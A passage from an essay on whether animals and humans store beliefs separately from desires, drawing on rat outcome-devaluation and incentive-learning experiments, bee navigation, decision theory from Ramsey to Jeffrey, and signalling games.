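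Millikan's animal that looks over a gap before it jumps is a harder case for the argument, because each perception of a possible jump seems to both describe the gap and direct the jump. If the animal can reason with such perceptions, premise 3 looks false. But to reason this way, the animal has to keep wanting to reach the other side while it considers one jump after another, so its goal is not part of any of those perceptions. It also has to be able to perceive a possible jump without jumping. While it does so, the perception does not direct its legs, and works as information about what would happen if it jumped. So the animal may have no permanent store of pure facts, but it does separate information from action while it considers its jumps.

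Hurley describes how a control system could develop this ability. An animal that waits to feel the results of each movement reacts slowly, so it can benefit from a mechanism that predicts those results from a copy of the command to its muscles. If the animal can also run this mechanism without sending the command, it can compare the likely results of several movements and choose one. On this account, a mechanism that first evolved to make movement smoother would give an animal a simple version of the conditional belief used in practical inference.

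This test is demanding, and it is easy to apply too loosely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls animals that try out actions internally "Popperian creatures", after Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories die in our stead. In some places Dennett counts an animal as Popperian if it merely uses information to filter which actions it tries, and so includes fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that a dog that has learned to respond to a bell would meet this standard. Trial and error in the head requires the animal to test an action internally as well as try it, by assessing what the action would lead to. Godfrey-Smith thinks people can do this and some mammals and birds might.

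Separating information from action also makes errors harder to detect. An animal tests a fused state whenever it acts on it, so a dog that confuses cats with rabbits will sooner or later get scratched. But information that is never acted on can't be tested this way. Millikan (2014), in *What's inside a thinking animal?*, suggests that humans check such information for consistency. If a substance seems to melt at the same temperature according to alcohol, mercury, gas and bimetallic thermometers, that is evidence that all four measure something real and that the observer can recognise the substance. On this view, an animal that stored facts for any purpose that might arise would also need a way to notice when those facts conflict.

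In *Reply to Alison Springle*, Millikan says that she wrote the earlier essay 20 years ago and would have to think again about whether animals are rational. She also warns against letting the question become a dispute about words.

### How much of life needs it?

Even if the whole argument is right, it may not matter much, because perceived opportunities for action seem to be enough for most of what animals and people do. Millikan herself thinks that people usually do little or no reasoning when they drive a car, hoe a garden or get dinner. They have usually reached the goal before, so they know roughly which stages lead to it, and perception guides the rest. She thinks that humans differ from other animals considerably in practical reasoning, but only in degree, and that the difference in kind lies in what information they can acquire.

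This is plausible for driving and dinner, and it explains why an animal might do well with very little separation. If tomorrow will be like today, an animal with cached values will choose as well as one with a model, and faster. But perceived opportunities are enough only while each step makes the next one visible. When the cooker breaks down, nothing the cook sees in the kitchen will prompt her to use the one next door. To think of that, she has to keep the goal of a hot meal after the usual means has failed, and remember the other cooker, which she may have seen while watering the neighbour's plants.

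Reasoning about how to reach a goal therefore requires more than reaching it. To reach a goal, an animal needs only to do the right thing in the circumstances it meets, and fused rules can be enough for that. To reason about how to reach it, the animal must be able to keep the goal while its options change, use information it acquired for another purpose, and assess a step before taking it. Some philosophers would require more. According to *Two kinds of purposive action*, an agent who acts for reasons is aware of them as reasons and is in a position to care whether the action is rational as well as whether it works. The animal that changes doors as soon as cheese loses its value need not care whether changing doors is rational.

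Success is therefore poor evidence of reasoning. A rat that has run to the cheese every day for a year might be relying on a fixed response, a cached value or a model of the maze, and another successful run would not distinguish between them. An experimenter would have to change how much the rat values the cheese while it is outside the maze, then see which way it goes before it has tasted the cheese in the maze again.

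## Do animals and people keep information and goals apart?

Psychologists have run this kind of test, called outcome devaluation, since about 1980, usually with a lever instead of a maze. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the food that pressing had earned, and injected others after the free food. The rats learned to avoid whichever food had preceded the nausea. When the lever came back, pressing it produced no food, and the rats that had learned to avoid the food they used to earn pressed less than the others.

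A rat that had stored only a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, or only a cached value for pressing, would have pressed as before, because it had never felt sick after pressing. To press less, a rat needs a record that pressing produces this food and a separate record of what the food is now worth. The researchers withheld the food during the test because a rat that got it could have learned to stop pressing from how it now tasted.

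Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, explains that we can't work out what an animal wants or thinks from its behaviour alone, because we need to know one to infer the other. Devaluation experiments avoid much of this problem because the experimenter changes how much the rat values the food without changing whatever it has learned about the lever.

Many researchers now compare two actions in the same rat. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats pressed one lever for food pellets and another for a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. Over five two-day cycles, half the rats received lithium chloride after the pellets and harmless saline after the solution, and the other half received the reverse. If a rat then neglects only one lever, the cause can't be a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the chamber.

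### What practice does

Rats don't always pass the test. Adams later compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with others that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but made no clear difference in the second. The usual explanation is that practice turns an action into a habit, which a cue can set off without any thought of the food. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as a seminal finding that researchers have repeatedly replicated in animals and humans.

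The effect is less regular than that suggests. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just drunk alcohol pressed less for it even after at least 100 training sessions, and some rats became more sensitive to devaluation with further practice. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that five rats working for sugar solution became insensitive to devaluation, while five working equally hard for grain pellets did not.

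Mark Bouton argues in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) that practice produces habits mainly when the animal predicts its reward so well that it stops attending to what it is doing. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make the action goal-directed again. If Bouton is right, a rat that fails the test after long training may still have the information about what pressing produces but not be using it.

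One animal can also have both arrangements at once. A rat that finds food in a maze may have learned where the food is, or only which way to turn. Researchers can tell which by starting the rat from the opposite side, where the old turn leads to the wrong place. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* reports that rats which had already eaten their fill of the reward mostly made the old turn, whereas hungry rats showed no such preference. Going to the place, unlike making the turn, seems to depend on how much the rat values the food.

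### A drink that the rat has never needed

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment in which Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for dry food pellets and the other for sugar solution. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards. Only the solution would relieve thirst, so a rat that knew which action produced it ought to have favoured that action. The rats did so only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty, even though neither the lever nor the chain had been present at the time.

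In what Dickinson calls incentive learning, a rat learns by experience how good a food or drink is in a given state of need, such as hunger or thirst. Until the rat has learned this, the need does not change how hard it works for that food or drink.

The same thing happens when a need gets weaker. Lopez and his colleagues gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half when they were thirsty and half when they had plenty of water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the final test, half of them could drink as much water as they wanted. The table gives each group's presses in that test as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

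| First tried the drink | Tested thirsty | Tested after free access to water |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| With plenty of water | 66% | 40% |

After drinking their fill of water, the rats pressed less for the drink only if they had previously tried it when they weren't thirsty. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues used two drinks and two actions, and the rats cut back mainly on the action that had produced the drink they had tried when they weren't thirsty. The change in value therefore affected a particular action through what that action produced.

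Nausea works in a similar way. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe studies in which rats became ill once after working for sugar solution. The rats later pressed the lever as much as ever unless they had tasted the solution again since the illness. Adams and Dickinson's rats had eaten the food and become ill several times, so they had had the chance to learn that they no longer liked it.

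Dickinson had the same experience on holiday in Sicily, according to the blog post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close to the stalls, and when he put a piece in his mouth he gagged.

Robert Rescorla's rats, by contrast, worked less for a food after a single bout of illness, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues thought the distance between the action and the food might explain this. In their earlier studies, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food, and illness reduced flap-pushing at once even when it left pressing unchanged. Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so pressing was the rats' last action before they reached the food.

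To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats then received an immediate injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. The other half received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first just as much. In another experiment, tasting the solution again after the illness reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

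So a rat can need water, know which action produces a drink, and still not work for that drink because it hasn't learned how good the drink would be. This learned estimate is separate from its thirst and from what it knows about the lever, whereas the simple pattern of practical inference includes only a goal and a belief about means. The rats also seem less sensible than people usually are, since a thirsty person who had only ever drunk lemonade with meals would not need to try it again to see that it would help.

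### Two criteria for belief and desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used such experiments to propose two criteria for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. The action must depend on the animal having learned that the action brings about the outcome, and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. An experimenter can test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, but has to change what the action leads to in order to test for the belief.

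One way is to give the animal free rewards. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that an animal that has learned to press for food presses less once food also arrives independently of pressing. It still likes the food, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. Papineau describes a refinement of this experiment, also by Dickinson. If a brief flash of light precedes each free delivery, the rats do learn to press, as though they attributed the free food to the flash and the rest to pressing. A rat that only tracked how often food followed a press would have no reason to behave differently with and without the flash.

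Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the test. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where a food bowl moved away twice as fast as they walked toward it, and came to them if they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl and reached it only about 30 per cent of the time. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that this success rate might be high enough to maintain a belief that approaching works.

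Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, reply with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the signal. After a while the pigeon stopped pecking, so the food came back. Because the signal now predicted food again, the pigeon resumed pecking, and it went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it restored the pecking.

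The criteria are better at showing that an action comes from a belief and a desire than at showing that it does not. Heyes and Dickinson grant that when behaviour fails to change, the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, a researcher who made rats thirsty without first letting them drink the sugar solution while thirsty would wrongly conclude that they did not know what pulling the chain produced. Allen and Bekoff also pointed out that a belief might affect an animal's behaviour without the animal using it rationally. Heyes and Dickinson answer that nobody has explained how to recognise such a belief from outside. That is a fair point about evidence, but an animal could still have beliefs that nobody knows how to detect.

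### Are the thirsty rats reasoning?

Dickinson thinks the rats that switched to the chain combined two facts. During training they learned that pulling the chain produces sugar solution, and later they learned that sugar solution relieves thirst. Neither they nor their ancestors had ever relieved thirst by pulling a chain. In Dickinson's view, the rats must have stored each fact in something like a sentence, because when they were hungry the solution was no better than the pellets, so they had no special reason to remember where it came from.

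Sterelny thinks association can explain the same behaviour if rats have many specific drives and what they learn to do depends on which drive is active. Papineau explains how this could work with the mechanism he uses for the primate and the apples. In his account, hungry rats come to want sugar solution for its own sake and learn to pull the chain to get it. Once they have drunk it while thirsty, thirst makes them want it too.

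Papineau points out that even if association explains the rats' behavior, their information is not tied to a single response. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever when a bell rings if it is hungry, and to pull a chain when the same bell rings if it is thirsty. Hearing the bell serves two motivations, which is Papineau's test for a decoupled representation. So by his definition, Sterelny cannot explain these rats' behavior by association and also hold that decoupled representations appeared only with the great apes.

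*Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study, provides a real example of this kind of combination. Rats followed a cue that indicated which response would be rewarded, but still cut back on that response when its outcome lost value. The researchers suggest that the cue indicated which connection between response and outcome currently held, rather than triggering the response directly.

Sterelny's reading also fits poorly with his idea that a drive signals a bodily imbalance. No imbalance corresponds to a lack of sugar solution in particular, and a want that thirst can trigger only after the rat has had a suitable drink looks more like a preference. The associative explanation may still correctly describe how the rat does it. But under that explanation, the rat has a goal that several needs can trigger and that experience can revise, which is much of what people mean by a desire.

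Sterelny and Papineau have a stronger case when they argue that the rats' knowledge of what pressing does is still tied to the lever, since these rats use that knowledge only in pressing or not pressing. Refuting this would require finding a rat that used the knowledge for another purpose, perhaps by waiting at the dish because it expected food when another rat pressed.

Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, warns against settling such disputes by assuming that the simpler explanation is right. In one experiment she discusses, chimpanzees preferred tokens that earned food for a neighbour as well as for themselves. They may have cared about the neighbour, or they may have come to like the sound of rustling paper, because the food was banana wrapped in paper and two animals unwrapping it made twice as much noise as one. Heyes wants researchers to spell out both explanations until they predict different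 results. Apparent planning needs the same treatment, since *What can associative learning do for planning?* found that a learning model with no plans reproduced the main results of studies with orangutans, bonobos and ravens.

### Craving what had always been disgusting

Rats in a new state of need can want something they have never tried in that state. In Robinson and Berridge's (2013) *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

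The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers with no solution. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change. Days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, much of the attraction was gone, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

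The rats had had only bad experiences with this lever, so a cached value would have kept them away. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats remembered that the lever predicted salt, not just that it predicted something nasty. Their brains then worked out what salt was worth in their present condition. The information stayed the same while the value went from strongly negative to strongly positive, so this experiment separates information from value as clearly as any of the others.

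The rats weren't reasoning about means, though. The lever wasn't salty, and pressing it had never produced salt, so a rat that wanted salt and understood its situation would have had no reason to chew it. Dayan and Berridge think that responses like these would probably continue even if they made the outcome worse, just as the pigeon kept pecking when this lost it food. The rats therefore meet something like Heyes and Dickinson's criterion for desire but not their criterion for belief.

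*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* offers a possible explanation for why these rats could act on a new need at once, while the thirsty rats had to learn: inborn circuits assign value to salt when the body lacks it, but receive only predictions about what is just about to happen. The salt lever came out eight seconds before the squirt, whereas a rat at the other lever still had to press, walk to the dish and open the flap. The proposal fits the difference between pressing and flap-pushing, as well as the watermelon case. It fits less well with earlier studies that Dayan and Berridge cite, in which rats newly short of salt would work for things they had learned to connect with it. Salt may be a special case, because a deficiency can kill an animal before it has time to learn what would cure it.

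Robinson and Berridge also found that the lever and the salt deficiency together produced far more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in motivation, than the deficiency did alone. They attribute the sudden attraction to dopamine circuits that include this area. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that rats wanted salt just as much after researchers blocked dopamine receptors there. The behaviour is better established than the explanation of how the brain produces it.

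### Why it is hard to give people habits

People do well on simple versions of the test. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes how someone who has eaten as much of one food as they want stops working for it but will usually still work for another. *Dopamine, psychosis and schizophrenia* notes that researchers can use nearly identical tasks with humans and rodents, and that healthy people favour the action whose outcome has kept its value.

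It has been surprisingly hard to get people to keep working for a reward they have stopped wanting. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people for either one day or three to press buttons for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing for it, much like Adams's rats after 500 presses.

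Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they tried five times to produce habits by overtraining and failed each time. Two attempts repeated the 2009 experiment, two used tasks in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and one tested whether people would slip into responses that no longer earned anything of value. People with a lot of practice were no worse at adjusting than people with a little. Four laboratories then ran a joint study, published in 2022, and again found no overall effect of the amount of training. A further analysis suggested that practice made less stressed participants more habitual, while more stressed participants were habitual from the start. This would be worth testing directly, since the analysis was exploratory.

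These failures do not prove that people have no cue-response links. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then swapped some of the keys. Given time, people pressed the correct new key. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, the people with the most practice often pressed the old one. Practice had created a link that people could override when they had time to think. People have that time in an ordinary devaluation test, which may be why such tests so rarely reveal habits in them. But rats in a lever box are not in a hurry either, so time alone does not explain why they seem to form habits more easily than people.

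Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested how people store the information itself. Participants learned two short sequences of states, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, where either the rewards had been swapped or each middle state now led to the other ending. Finally, they said which starting state they preferred. After either change, they should now prefer the other starting state, but they had to work this out because they had not gone through the whole sequence since the change.

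People switched more readily when the rewards had changed than when the routes had. If they had used only a successor representation, they would have failed when the routes changed, and if they had used a full model, they would have done equally well in both cases. The researchers concluded that people use a mixture. On this evidence, people keep goals separate from information more reliably than they keep information in pieces they can recombine.

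### Bees and their maps

Peter Carruthers argued in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004) that even honeybees have beliefs and desires. A bee that knows the distance and direction of some flowers can use this information to fly to them when it is looking for nectar, to fly the opposite way when it is going home, and to dance for other bees once it gets there. Millikan had allowed that a bee's inner map would be a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee used it only to fly to the food, and Carruthers in effect replied that bees use it for more than that.

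Randolf Menzel and colleagues provided further evidence in 2005 by tracking bees with radar. They caught bees that had been feeding and released them somewhere else. The bees first flew as if nobody had moved them, then searched for a while, and then flew to the hive, either directly or by way of the feeder. If the bees were choosing between two destinations from a place where they had not learned a route to either, they were combining a map with a goal.

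Another often-cited experiment has not held up. James Gould reported that bees ignored dances for food in the middle of a lake, as though they had checked the location against a mental map and rejected it. Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated the work in 2008 and found that bees followed dances for the lake about as readily as dances for land.

Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner argued in 2011 that insects don't need a map to navigate as well as they do. An insect that keeps a running record of its distance and direction from home can store the direction of a good feeding place, reverse it to get back, and use familiar views to correct its course. Menzel's displaced bees might have been steering by a familiar skyline. But this dispute is about the form of the information, and Carruthers's argument requires only that the information serve more than one goal. Even on the simpler explanation, something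 in the bee has to determine whether a stored direction sends it out or brings it home. The stored direction is therefore decoupled by Papineau's test, although a fixed rule such as "fly out when empty, fly back when full" would be enough to pass that test.

Heyes and Dickinson write that a bee's cognitive map counts as a genuine belief only if it can control behaviour that is rational given what the map represents. Well-adapted behaviour in natural surroundings is not evidence of this, because natural selection could have produced it without any reasoning by the bee. Researchers therefore have to put the animal in a situation where the usual rules do not apply. Association is a plausible alternative explanation, since bees learn which flower colours to prefer by association, and Heyes cites evidence that their learning shares some of the finer features of conditioning in mammals.

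Makoto Mizunami and colleagues ran a test similar to devaluation on crickets. They taught the crickets that an odour came with water, then let them drink as much as they wanted. Once they were no longer thirsty, crickets that had been trained briefly stopped responding to the odour, while those with extended training kept responding. More training seems to make an insect's response less sensitive to its needs, as it did with Adams's rats, though the crickets had learned only what the odour predicted, not what their own actions would produce.

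## What settles whether a state is a belief or a desire?

A rat that has felt sick after eating a food presses a lever less often to get it, and psychologists conclude that the rat wants the food less but still knows what the lever produces. No label in the rat's brain marks one state as a belief and the other as a desire, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes them. Some think the difference lies in the rat's behaviour, including what it would do in other circumstances. Others think it depends on how the rat uses each state, just as the same list of groceries can be used for shopping or as an inventory. Still others hold that beliefs and desires must be distinct items inside the animal.

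### Likely rain, or a strong dislike of getting wet

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of the behavioural answer. It defines desire in the familiar way, as a disposition to do what one believes will bring about the thing desired, and defines belief similarly. Someone believes that it will rain if she tends to do what would satisfy her desires in a world where it rains and her other beliefs are true. Each definition refers to the other state, so an observer has to work out both at once.

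A single choice is never enough to separate a person's beliefs from her desires. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella and counts the nuisance of carrying it as a loss of 1. If she gives rain a 0.5 chance and counts a soaking as a loss of 4, her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she does better to carry it. The same is true if she gives rain a 0.2 chance and counts a soaking as a loss of 10, since 0.2 × 10 is also 2. Any probability of rain and loss from a soaking whose product is more than 1 would explain her choice.

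In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey argued that a wider range of choices could separate the two. He wanted, in a phrase that *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* quotes, "a purely psychological method of measuring belief". As *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* explains, he began with "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth or falsity makes no difference to the person. How a coin lands is usually one. Suppose the woman prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't mind whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round. If *t* and *c* are the values of the drinks and *p* is her confidence in heads, then

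*pt* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*t*

which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*t* − *c*) = 0. Since *t* and *c* differ, *p* must be 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* also concludes.

We can now use the coin to measure how much she minds getting wet. We offer her a choice between carrying the umbrella and taking a path where a sprinkler will soak her only if the coin lands heads twice, a chance of 1 in 4. If a soaking is a loss of 4, the path has an expected loss of 1, the same as carrying the umbrella, and she won't mind which she does. If a soaking is a loss of 10, the path has an expected loss of 2.5 and she will carry the umbrella. Once we know how bad a soaking is for her, we can use her choices about the umbrella to work out how likely she thinks rain is. If a soaking is a loss of 4 and she would leave the umbrella at home only if the nuisance of carrying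 it rose above 2, she gives rain a chance of 2/4, or 0.5. Ramsey's method needs neutral propositions to start from, although Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem meant to do without them.

The statistician Leonard Savage published a more influential theory in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), he distinguished outcomes, which people care about, from states of the world, which they are unsure of and can't control. To find out which of two states someone thinks more likely, we ask which one she would rather bet on for the same prize. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy six axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities and a scale of values that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

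This works only if the prize is worth the same to her whatever the weather. The table compares a woman for whom that is true with one who cares more about everything that happens to her when it rains.

| | Rain has a chance of 0.5 | Rain has a chance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a prize in rain / in dry weather | 10 / 10 | 25 / 6.25 |
| Value of carrying an umbrella in rain / in dry weather | −1 / −1 | −2.5 / −0.625 |
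| Value of a soaking | −4 | −10 |
| Expected value of a bet on rain | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value of a bet on dry weather | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value of carrying the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Expected value of leaving it at home | −2 | −2 |

The two women will make the same choices in every case, because each difference in value cancels a difference in probability. Savage's method therefore assigns both of them a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for the second. She still satisfies his axiom of State Neutrality, which requires only that a person rank outcomes in the same order in every state, because she prefers a prize to no prize in any weather. The method needs the stronger assumption that the difference in value between the outcomes is the same size in every state.

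One could try to avoid this by including the weather in the outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome should be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's proof requires preferences over every way of pairing states with outcomes, so the person would have to rank an act that results in her drinking lemonade in hot weather if the day is cold. His method also requires states that her choice does not make more or less likely. A smoker who is thinking of quitting can't use her lifespan as such a state, and an observer must already know something about her beliefs to find a suitable one.

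Richard Jeffrey's theory, which David Lewis used in his argument against desire as belief, asks people to rank only things that they think possible. It makes no division between outcomes and states. Every proposition has both a probability and a desirability, which is the weighted average that Lewis wrote as V(A):

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*p*ᵢ) × P(*p*ᵢ | *p*)

The drawback of this simplicity is that a person's preferences no longer fix her probabilities. Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of −4 and 4. We can multiply the probability of each by 1 + 0.15 × its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number. The multiplier for rain is 0.4, so its probability becomes 0.2 and its desirability −10. The multiplier for dry weather is 1.6, so its probability becomes 0.8 and its desirability 2.5. If we treat every more detailed possibility in the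 same way, the woman's ranking of them all stays the same. Her preferences therefore fit both someone who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and someone who thinks dry weather four times as likely. The change is impossible only if something is so bad that its multiplier would be zero or less, which is why preferences do fix the probabilities when there is no limit to how good or bad things can be.

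Richard Bradley showed that preferences can fix the probabilities if people also rank conditionals, such as "if it rains, I win the prize". The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right as it stands, because reasonable conditions on what people prefer should not be enough to determine what they believe. He would add conditions on belief itself. Joyce's response seems better, because someone who was indifferent between all outcomes could still think rain more likely than snow, even though none of her choices would show it.

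### When a signal means both "it is so" and "do this"

How a state is used is easier to study in communication, where the user is a separate animal or person. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) starts with simple cases, such as Paul Revere's lantern code in the American Revolution (as recounted in Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). One lantern meant the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. In such cases, a sender observes how things are and makes a sign, and a receiver observes the sign and acts.

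The smallest game of this kind has two situations, two signals and two acts. Each act suits one situation, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. They do best with a code that gives each situation its own signal and each signal its own act. For example, the sender shows one lantern when the enemy is coming by land, and the receiver responds by defending the road. The lantern could mean "they are coming by land" or "defend the road", and nothing in the game favours either reading. Artiga found the same double content in every representation that Millikan's theory covers. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* says that the signals that evolve in these games seem to be "hybrids between assertions and directives".

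Lewis proposed classifying signals by who is free to deliberate, the sender or the receiver. A signal is indicative if the sender only reports the situation and the receiver has to work out what to do. It is imperative if the sender works out what to do and the receiver does it, as when a doctor prescribes a pill without explaining the illness. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral.

Simon Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) applies the criterion to animals. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes use the bird call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a bird that is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the calls may differ in urgency rather than in the type of predator. The ground call would then leave other squirrels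 time to decide what to do, while the bird call would make them run.

In Huttegger's model, both players also choose whether to deliberate. In one situation they succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once, and in the other only if the receiver deliberates instead. In simulations where successful strategies spread, the players always ended up with one imperative and one indicative signal. Huttegger then let them earn half the payoff when the wrong player deliberated. About 80 per cent of the runs still produced both kinds of signal, while in the rest one player did all the deliberating and every signal was of the same kind. The players need no beliefs or desires for this, because "deliberation" covers any processing of information, even by a cell.

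Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports an objection by Kevin Zollman to Huttegger's model. Someone who knows the model's code can infer from each signal both the situation and what the receiver will do. Zollman thinks that an indicative should identify the situation but not the act, and an imperative should identify the act but not the situation. His 2011 game does this by adding another receiver.

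Suppose a lookout shouts to two sailors, Ann and Ben. When the wind comes from the left, Ann should haul on a rope while Ben bails out water. When it comes from the right, they should swap jobs. Everyone gets a payoff of 1 if both sailors do the right job, and 0 otherwise. The lookout has only two words, "red" and "blue", but can shout a different one to each sailor. Two kinds of code always get both sailors to do the right job.

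| | Wind from the left | Wind from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Words stand for winds | "Red" to both: Ann hauls, Ben bails | "Blue" to both: Ann bails, Ben hauls |
| Words stand for jobs | "Red" to Ann, who hauls; "blue" to Ben, who bails | "Blue" to Ann, who bails; "red" to Ben, who hauls |

If the words stand for winds, anyone on board who hears "red" learns where the wind is, but one sailor responds by hauling and the other by bailing, so "red" is indicative. If the words stand for jobs, either sailor responds to "red" by hauling. A passenger who overhears the word without knowing whom it is for learns nothing about the wind, so "red" is imperative.

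The sailors do the same work in a given wind under either code, so someone who watched only the weather and the work could not tell which code they were using. Studying Ann alone would not help, because under both codes she hears "red" when the wind is from the left, and hauls. The observer would have to compare her with Ben. If the same holds inside a head, whether a state is indicative may depend on how several systems use it, and a state with a single use may be neither purely indicative nor purely imperative, which fits Millikan's view of the chick.

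In Zollman's game, no code that works contains both indicative and imperative signals. Chen's newer model allows both, in messages with two parts. The sender sees two facts, and only the receiver sees a third. One of the sender's facts determines whether the receiver needs to consider the third. In some codes the players learn, one part of the message marks whether the other part is enough to act on. Chen reads the mark for "enough" as imperative. The mark is less like an order than that word suggests, because the other part of the message still reports how things are, whereas "Close the door" describes something that is not yet so.

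All these models separate information from commands better than they separate beliefs from desires. The woman's desire to stay dry does not specify which movements to make. Like her belief that the umbrella is in the closet, it leaves her to work out what to do, so both states would be indicative by Lewis's criterion. To tell them apart by their use, we have to return to direction of fit, which is also why the preferences in active inference count as desires.

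### Inner items or a useful interpretation

According to Jerry Fodor, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, a psychological theory includes beliefs and desires only if it includes states inside the head that meet three conditions. It must be possible to evaluate the states by their content, for instance as true or false. They must be able to cause things, and the generalisations of ordinary psychology must be largely true of them. On this view, the belief about the umbrella and the desire to stay dry are separate states in the woman's head, and each helps cause her to go to the closet.

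Daniel Dennett sets a much weaker condition, holding that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Thermometers don't count as believers, because we can explain them at least as well without beliefs and desires. But a description can be useful on this view even if it matches no item inside the system. In his example, a programmer remarks that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps an opponent, although no line of the program contains such an instruction.

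Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, notes that on Dennett's view one believer might look up its responses in a huge chart, while another processed sentences in its head. The animal with a fused rule for each of its 200 combinations of goal and situation is a small version of the first. Dennett could credit it with beliefs and desires if doing so predicted its behaviour better than a list of rules did. Fodor could not, because nothing in the animal represents a goal separately from the situation in which the animal acts on it. They would therefore also disagree about whether fused states rule out reasoning. For Dennett, a creature that acted rationally across a wide enough range of cases would have beliefs and desires however it worked inside.

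In practice, these views conflict less often than this suggests. A chart with 200 entries that covers ten goals fails as soon as the animal acquires an eleventh, and Dennett counts what the animal would do then as part of its behaviour. Only an impossibly large chart would match a reasoner in every new case. But the dispute matters for an animal that we have observed only in familiar surroundings, because an interpretation that is useful there may be a poor guide to what the animal will do elsewhere.

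Millikan argues that a creature's rational behaviour so far gives us reason to expect more only if we suppose that natural selection, or something it produced, designed the creature to behave rationally. Similarly, if the ink marks on one corner of a sheet resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we have no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of the city unless we think somebody drew a map. She concludes that this history of design makes it true that a creature has beliefs and desires, and that Dennett's useful interpretations depend on it. This is a good objection to defining belief by present behaviour, but it does not support Fodor's separate items, since natural selection could also design a chart.

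### Agents that keep their goals in a text file

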